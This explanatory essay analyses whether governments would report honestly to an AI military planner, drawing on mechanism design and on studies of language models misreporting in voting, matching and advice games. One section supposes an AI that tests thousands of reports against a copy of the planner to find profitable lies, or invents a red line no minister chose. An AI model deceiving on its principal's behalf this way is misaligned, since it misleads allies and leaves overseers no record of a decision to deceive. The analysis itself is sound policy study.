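A government might let a language model report its preferences, so it matters whether these models notice when lying would get a better outcome. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this for voting but gives no results for any language model. The test contains 600 elections with five voters, three to five options and five different voting rules. The model sees its own ranking, the other four ballots and the rule, and then votes. Depending on the version, the instructions tell it to vote sincerely, tell it to get the best winner it can, remind it that honest voting is important, or ask it to act as an expert.

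A program tries every possible ballot, so the researchers know that a profitable lie exists in exactly half of the elections. In those elections, a randomly chosen ballot succeeds 22 percent of the time, so a model must beat that rate to show any skill. Random ballots do worst under the Borda count, which awards points by rank (13 percent), and best under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option in each round (30 percent). Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite earlier work that trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for those networks to manipulate and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard, so a rule under which random ballots rarely succeed may still be vulnerable to a trained manipulator.

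Results exist for matching, in which participants rank partners or places and a rule pairs them up. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play five applicants competing for five places. Every applicant knew everyone's preferences, which makes lying easiest. The researchers ran each setting 100 times.

| Rule | Strategyproof for applicants? | Honest rankings by models | Honest rankings by people |
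|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |

Under deferred acceptance, each place provisionally keeps the best applicant so far, and those it rejects apply to their next choice. The efficiency-adjusted version can give applicants better places, but they can sometimes gain by lying. The figures for people come from other researchers' experiments. Those for choosing in random order are only a rough comparison because the instructions differed.

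The models lied far more under the simple Boston rule, in which places accept applicants permanently in each round, and those that lied generally got better places. Under the more complicated efficiency-adjusted rule, their lies often backfired. They also made mistakes under a rule called top trading cycles, where Gemini's rankings were usually honest only 70 to 90 percent of the time, although lying could not help. Honesty also varied with the story the models were given. They were honest about 58 percent of the time as job seekers and 62 percent as students or parents.

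Some of the models' honesty may have come from memory. Hoshino and colleagues noticed that the models mentioned the names of rules and the best strategies unprompted. A rule written for an alliance's planner would not be in their training data. They also ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting at "none", so a model that could reason first might find more opportunities to misreport.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that all four model families it tested misreported under standard deferred acceptance. This need not contradict the 95 percent figure, since a model that is honest 95 percent of the time still misreports sometimes. But it means a government could not assume its model would recognise a safe rule.

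*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers in the Crawford–Sobel setting, where the adviser's aims differ slightly from the decision maker's. Across 39,569 messages, the models by default reported the true figure plus the extra amount they wanted. In the air-defence example, a model speaking for an ally that needed 40 batteries and wanted 45 would ask for 45. A planner that had learned this habit would subtract five, and the ally would get only the 40 it needed.

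When the researchers told the models how many vague messages the theory predicts, the strongest reasoning model used exactly the predicted ranges in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, while models without reasoning never did. Being vague increased the model's losses in 29 of 32 cases, because the decision maker had already learned to interpret its messages. The experiment therefore shows that some models can follow a sophisticated strategy, but not whether they would adopt one when it would benefit them.

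### If an AI writes each government's report

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so that people don't have to keep coming back to read and write as a discussion develops. Governments have staff for this, but in a fast-moving war they might also want an AI to answer the planner's questions.

An AI with a copy of the planner could try thousands of reports against many guesses about the other allies and discard the reports likely to backfire. It could find lies that people miss or, as in Kube and Puppe's committee experiment, are too cautious to try. Showing governments which plan each report would produce would reassure them under a strategyproof rule but help them cheat under any other.

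Under a strategyproof rule, the AI could instead prevent mistakes by explaining to ministers why reporting their preferences honestly is their best strategy. If the matching results apply here, AI-written reports would improve outcomes under good rules but worsen them under bad ones.

If an official tells an AI to "write the report that gets us the best plan", the AI might invent a red line that no minister ever discussed, even though the official had not decided to lie about anything in particular. Historians could study Marshall's threat of 1942 because his staff had written down their reasoning, but in this case there might be no record of anyone deciding to deceive. However, if the government kept the AI's drafts, investigators might more easily see which version came first.

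An AI could also misstate a government's preferences by accident. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that learned from people's choices with one that followed their written instructions. About three quarters of the subjects conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices as through instructions. Those who chose to rely on written instructions believed that these worked better for them, but on average they were wrong. A cabinet might similarly overestimate how well its written brief conveys what it wants.

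*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to recognise when stated preferences do not determine a choice. If ministers wanted a short war and few casualties but had never decided which mattered more, the AI they had briefed might decide for them. The planner would then receive a firm position that no minister had taken, and the other allies might wrongly suspect a bluff.

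### From thousands of labelers to a few governments

The negative results apply to war planning better than the positive ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that honest reporting conflicts with a good total outcome for some simple sets of preferences, and a planner that has to handle every set of preferences has to handle those too. Their median method and the separate votes work only under assumptions that usually don't hold in a campaign.

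The median method works less well with few principals. It approaches the best total only as the number of labelers grows, because the median of a large group drawn from one population tends to be close to its average. Part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labelers, so going from 3 to 300 would cut that part by a factor of ten, but an alliance of three governments cannot add hundreds more. However, the 1/k limit is less severe for three governments than for thousands of labelers.

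War also offers fewer chances for the results of random choices to even out. A chatbot that follows a random labeler on each question will eventually please most people, but an alliance that draws one government's war plan by lot may have no second draw. The planner also could not easily learn an ally's habits the way the decision maker in *Truthful AI Advisors* did, because it would see few reports from each government, and the stakes might change how the government behaved.

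The planner could collect more evidence by asking officials to compare hundreds of imaginary campaigns. Some of their answers would conflict even if they were all honest. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people who saw the same comparison again changed their answer 6.9 percent of the time. Officials might also take imaginary campaigns less seriously than real ones, or answer strategically because they knew what the planner was for.

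The models in these studies all start from a fixed list of features or options, whereas governments would probably explain their aims in ordinary language. That would let them mention things the planner's designers had forgotten, but it would also let A add its islet to the list. The planner would have to decide whether "we attach great importance to the islet" means a weight of 2 or 10, and whether "unacceptable" means a red line or just a strong dislike. A rule that was strategyproof when governments reported numbers would not protect the alliance if they could gain by choosing words that the planner turned into larger numbers.

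## What would make honest reports more likely, and at what cost?

An alliance that cannot make its planner strategyproof can still try to reduce what governments gain by lying. It could charge for red lines, ration them, check them, keep them secret, or rely on governments' desire to protect their reputations. All five can help, but they are weakest in a major war.

### Charging for red lines

In the earlier example, three allies want campaign intensities of 20, 60 and 90. If A falsely claims that it will accept nothing above 40, the plan moves from 56.7 to 40 and A's loss falls from 36.7 points to 20.

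Now suppose the limit is real: A's governing coalition would collapse over any plan above 40, and A would lose 100 points. The claim then saves A 80 points instead of 16.7. With a charge of 30 points for each red line, A would benefit from making the claim only when the limit is real.

| | A makes no claim | A claims "nothing above 40" and pays 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is false | Loses **36.7** | Loses 50 |
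| The limit is real | Loses 100 | Loses **50** |

Any charge between 16.7 and 80 would do this. A charge of 33.3 would also equal the total harm to B and C, which each lose 16.7 points when A's red line lowers the plan to 40. But if B and C received the money as compensation, C could raise its share from 16.7 to 20 by reporting an ideal of 100.

Trade agreements have a similar problem. Most contain an escape clause that lets a government suspend a concession when pressure at home becomes too strong, and its partners cannot see how strong the pressure is. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) showed that a clause governments can use without penalty can be worthless, because every government will claim enough pressure to use it. The clause can become useful if a government that uses it must compensate its partner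 or wait before using it again.

The size of the charge matters too. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that governments will constantly use an escape clause that carries a small charge, but will abandon the whole agreement under severe pressure if the charge is too large.

Allies would probably compensate each other with troops or tasks. Something close to this happened in 2011. In January Germany turned down a NATO request for crews to fly AWACS surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan. The foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, said Germany's main focus there was training, according to Reuters' *Germany turns down NATO request for more AWACS in Afghanistan* (2011). In March, after Germany refused to join the air campaign over Libya, its cabinet offered up to 300 soldiers for the Afghan flights to relieve the strain on NATO, as DW's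 *German AWACS answer* (2011) reported. This freed other countries' crews for Libya. The defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, denied that it was a direct exchange, according to Pakistan Today's *Germany plans Afghan-Mediterranean AWACS shuffle*. Still, Germany took on more of the work in one mission after staying out of another, though nobody had set the terms in advance.

A charge fails against a bluffer who cares intensely about the plan. Suppose A has no real limit but loses five points, instead of one, for each unit between the plan and its ideal. A false red line then gains A 83 points, more than the 80 a real one was worth, so any charge high enough to deter the bluffer would also deter the honest ally. The charge measures how much A would give up to get its way, not whether it would walk out. If the planner's only goal is the highest total, this may be acceptable, because A gains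 more than B and C lose. But the planner would also wrongly rule out a plan at 45 that A would have tolerated.

It also fails if an ally with a real limit has too little ammunition to give up in exchange. If A can spare only 20 points' worth, it cannot secure its red line and does better to leave. If each ally then loses 60 points, the total loss is 180, twice what it would have been if the planner had respected the limit without asking for anything in return.

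Economists have studied credits as a substitute for money. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), each participant gets a fixed budget of credits that have no value outside the procedure. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to a series of decisions about shared goods, and deducts from each budget what the participant would otherwise have paid in money. An alliance could give a poor ally on the front line a larger budget than its wealth would suggest, but the governments would first have to negotiate the budgets.

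Governments might also avoid the charge for a red line by objecting in some other way, such as reporting that their pilots lack training for night missions. Rosendorff and Milner note a similar option in trade, where industries seeking protection from imports can use anti-dumping complaints, which usually cost the country less than the escape clause.

### Three vital decisions out of ten

An alliance could limit the number of strong claims each ally makes instead of charging for them. Suppose it must decide separately whether to strike each of ten targets, and each ally is equally likely to be for or against each strike. An ally gains 5 points for getting its way on each of the three decisions vital to it and 1 point on each of the other seven. Each ally may mark three decisions as vital. The planner counts a marked vote as 5 and an unmarked one as 1, and the side with the higher total wins.

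If A cannot predict where B and C will put their marks, it gets its way 64.5 percent of the time without a mark and about 87 percent of the time with one. A mark therefore adds about 1.1 points to A's expected score on a vital decision but only 0.2 on an ordinary one, so A does best by using its marks honestly, which gives it an expected 17.6 of the 22 points available. If marks were unlimited, every ally would mark all ten decisions, which would amount to ordinary majority voting. A would then get its way 75 percent of the time and expect 16.5 points.

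Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, studied a general method that requires each participant's claims across many decisions to match how often that participant really holds each preference. They proved that as the number of decisions grows, everyone can be almost fully honest in equilibrium, and the loss caused by private information shrinks towards zero. The method needs no money and no common scale for comparing participants, and even groups that cheat together gain almost nothing in the limit. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later found that one bound was too tight, but the theorem holds with a looser one.

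The number of decisions has to be large because real preferences rarely fit the ration exactly. If each decision has a 30 percent chance of being vital to A, exactly three out of ten will be vital only 27 percent of the time. If five are vital, A has to leave two unmarked, and if only one is, it has to mark two that don't matter much. On average, A has to misstate about 11 percent of its preferences over ten decisions, but only about 1.2 percent over a thousand. This fits Jackson and Sonnenschein's result that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions.

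The decisions also need to be comparable and unconnected. A long air campaign, with hundreds of targets to approve, comes closest, but destroying one bridge changes the value of destroying the next. Reports also become less honest when principals learn each other's marks in advance. If A learns that C has marked a decision and is on A's side, A knows the two of them will win even if B marks it too, so A will save its own mark for a decision it cares about less.

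The method fails when a single choice is decisive. If there is only one decision, every ally will mark it, unless the ration is zero and none can. Adding minor decisions doesn't help much. If one of the ten decisions is whether to invade, all three allies will mark it, the marks will cancel out, and the majority will win even if the invasion threatens the third ally's survival.

Allied governments that attach caveats to their troops routinely withdraw from individual decisions, which would also undermine a ration. Jackson and Sonnenschein let participants reject the whole package after seeing it, but warn that if they could withdraw from individual decisions, some could gain by lying about those decisions and then opting out. Preventing this requires a further change to the rule.

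### Checking what governments can prove

The planner's staff could check some claims by reading a country's constitution, looking up whether its parliament has approved a mandate, and asking to see the orders its troops have received.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied partial verification, in which the truth about a person limits which lies that person can tell. The revelation principle, under which a designer loses nothing by asking for honest reports, does not always hold in this case. An example that Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, adapted from their paper shows why. In military terms, suppose the planner wants to excuse governments with a real legal or political obstacle from a bombing mission. There are three kinds of government:

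- X's constitution forbids the mission, and its parliament would also vote against it if asked.
- Y's parliament has voted against the mission.
- Z has no real obstacle. Its parliament supports the mission, but a friendly lawyer could read its vague constitution as forbidding it.

If the planner accepts legal opinions, Z will produce one. The planner should therefore accept only a parliamentary vote, which X and Y can supply and Z cannot. But X then has to present its legal obstacle as a political one. Ball and Kattwinkel avoid this problem by separating the claim from the test, so X can give its real reason and the planner can still ask it for a vote.

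Checks also take time and staff, so it matters which claims to check. Suppose the alliance has one spare air-defence battery. Only each ally knows how useful the battery would be to the alliance on its territory, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. All three want the battery regardless. A check reveals the truth and costs the equivalent of 8 points. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, proved that the best rule is to choose a favourite in advance, say A:

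1. If neither B nor C claims more than 40, A gets the battery and the planner checks nobody.
2. If B or C claims more than 40, the planner checks the highest of the three claims and sends the battery there if the claim is true.

No lie succeeds under this rule, because B and C can win only with a claim that the planner checks, and A wins without making a claim when theirs are low. The cut-off is 40 because at that value the two options are equally good. Giving A the battery without a check is worth 50 on average. Choosing the better of A and a rival worth 40 is worth 58 on average, which falls to 50 after subtracting 8 for the check.

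Ben-Porath and colleagues found that a participant is more likely to be the best choice of favourite if checking it takes more resources. An ally could therefore have a reason to make itself hard to inspect.

For a yes-or-no decision, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, found that the best rule lets participants either simply vote or claim a specific gain or loss. The planner discounts each claim by the cost of checking it and checks only the claims that change the result. Suppose a plain vote counts for 10 and a check costs 5. B claims that a second front would be worth 40 to it, C simply votes in favour, and A claims that it would lose 60. After the discount the total is 35 + 10 − 55 = −10, so the alliance rejects the second front. If A had simply voted against, the total would have been 35 and the second front would have been approved, so the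 planner checks A's claim. It need not check B's, because the alliance would have rejected the second front even if B had simply voted in favour.

Erlanson and Kleiner point out that checking reports suits information based on hard facts, while preferences are usually impossible to verify. The German case of 2011 shows how closely facts and preferences can be connected. De Maizière said that AWACS flights in support of strikes on Libya would require a mandate from the Bundestag, the German parliament, and added, "We don't want to seek this". A lawyer could check that Germany needed a mandate, but the actual limit was the government's decision not to ask for one.

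The flights over Afghanistan raised the same difficulty. Watching America's *General Petraeus Asks for German AWACS Crews in Afghanistan* (2010), a translation of a German report, said that in December 2010 Berlin feared it would need a new mandate and would struggle to justify the mission. Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011) reported that the Bundestag approved the crews on 25 March 2011 by 407 votes to 113, with 32 abstentions. The vote might have gone differently before the dispute over Libya, so it does not prove the earlier fear was false. But checking the law in December would have given a planner no information about how parliament would vote.

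Checks are even less useful against concealment. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, anyone can fail a test on purpose, for instance by withholding a document. The planner can reward a government for producing a written ban on certain missions, but it cannot sensibly reward one for having no papers about keeping an enemy port after the war, because a government that had such papers would withhold them.

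Penalties for lying would also be mild, because an alliance cannot fine or imprison a member government. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), studies how to award a prize when the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With few competitors, the best rule gives the prize to the highest claim but restricts how high or low a claim can be. An alliance that could investigate only after the war might cap what its members could claim, though the cap would also prevent a government with extreme needs from reporting them in full.

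### Secret reports and a neutral host

Governments might be more candid if neither their allies nor their voters could read their reports. A neutral country or an international staff could run the planner on computers that no member controlled. Every member could inspect the software, and the operator would release only the plan and then delete the reports. The experiment with a computer mediator showed that people can be more willing to admit weakness to a program than to an opponent.

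A host for the planner would be hard to find. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* notes that political barriers make even allies reluctant to share the sensitive data that military AI depends on. The planner requires both a government's political limits and the location of its ammunition, and a government might trust a neutral country only with the limits.

With only a few principals, the plan itself can also reveal what they reported. If the planner averages the reports and announces 56.7, C can subtract its own 90 from the total of 170 and work out that A and B reported 80 between them. If B's wish for 60 is well known, A must have reported 20. Using the median reveals less. If the plan is 60 and C reported 90, C knows that one of the others reported 60 and that the other reported 60 or less. A red line is harder to hide, because if the plan stops at exactly 40, everybody can tell that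 somebody insisted on 40.

Secrecy also makes it harder for legislatures to hold governments to account. Germany abstained when the UN Security Council approved military action in Libya, and publicly stayed out of the campaign. The Local later reported that Germany had been quietly helping, including by sending personnel to NATO headquarters to assist with decisions about bombing targets. Confidential reports would make it easier for governments to do this. A's government could assure its parliament that it would accept nothing above 50 while telling the planner that it would accept 80. When the plan came out at 56.7, ministers could blame their allies.

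A committee of each country's parliament could read its own government's report in confidence, but such committees are a weak safeguard. A handful of American legislators knew about the bombing of Cambodia in 1969, and the rest of Congress found out four years later. If governments published their red lines and kept only the importance of each aim secret, voters could see what their government had refused to do. But ministers would also have a reason to announce strict limits to win public approval.

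### Reputation and the next war

Secret reports would also prevent allies from keeping track of who had lied to them. Allies work together for decades, so if a government is caught inventing a limit, the others may not believe the next one it reports.

Suppose being believed is worth 10 points to A in every later operation, a lie by A has a 50 percent chance of being discovered, and after each operation there is an 80 percent chance of another. A can then expect four more operations, so it would lose an average of 20 points by lying. That is more than the 16.7 points it would gain, so A does better to be honest.

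If a major war puts five times as much at stake, the false red line gains A 83 points, while being believed in later, smaller operations is worth the same as before. A also has less reason to expect later operations if the alliance might not survive. If the chance of another operation fell from 80 to 50 percent, A could expect only one more, and the lie would reduce its later gains by 5 points on average. Bagwell and Staiger found a similar limit in trade, where governments that care too little about the future may be unable to sustain any commitment that depends on their own interest in keeping it.

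Reputational penalties can also discourage honesty, because allies notice a refusal much more easily than a lie. According to the German research institute SWP (2013), other NATO members criticised Germany for withdrawing its AWACS personnel over Afghanistan and Libya. Yet Westerwelle said he had told the NATO commander weeks earlier that Germany would not take part in the Afghan flights. If allies resent an open refusal, a government may learn to agree first and hold back later.

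A government may even want to be known for never giving way. Rosendorff and Milner cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for longer. They suggest that escape clauses can reduce this effect, because a government that dislikes the result can later suspend part of the agreement, pay the penalty and return with its reputation intact. An open charge for red lines might help an alliance in the same way. If a government had paid for its exemption, it would have less reason to hide the exemption, and its allies would be less likely to resent it.

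### Leaving the bargain to the governments

An alliance could also accept some gaming and keep the negotiation among its governments. The planner would only estimate the likely results of each option, such as how long a campaign at an intensity of 40 would last, how many soldiers would die, whose ports the enemy would strike, and what would change if A's pilots stayed at home. Governments would not tell it their preferences, and it would not recommend a plan.

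A minister who announces a false red line at a meeting has to defend it to colleagues, who can ask questions, offer something in return or let the minister quietly drop it. Ministers still answer to their parliaments for what they agree to. Negotiation would not make governments honest, though, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers it too.

A planner that showed its principals the consequences of their proposals could expose some empty promises and threats. In April 1942, such a planner could have shown the British and Americans how many ships and landing craft a landing in France that autumn would tie up, and Churchill would have found it harder to keep his doubts to himself. In July, it could have shown at once how much Marshall's proposed shift to the Pacific depended on British ships.

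The planner would still depend on governments for much of its information. Instead of inventing a red line, a government that disliked a plan could overstate the casualties its troops would suffer. It could also use the planner to find out which of its threats would hurt an ally most. If A asked about a campaign at 80, the others might conclude that A would accept one, so each government would need a private copy of the planner. The copies would have to give the same answers to the same questions, or the allies would argue about the forecasts as well.

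Negotiation also takes time. Governments have weeks to settle the aims of a planned offensive, but if an enemy fires missiles at several members at once, they may have minutes to decide which launchers to strike and whose cities to defend first. They would have to agree on instructions for such an attack in advance, and in those talks each government would again have a reason to exaggerate what it could not accept.
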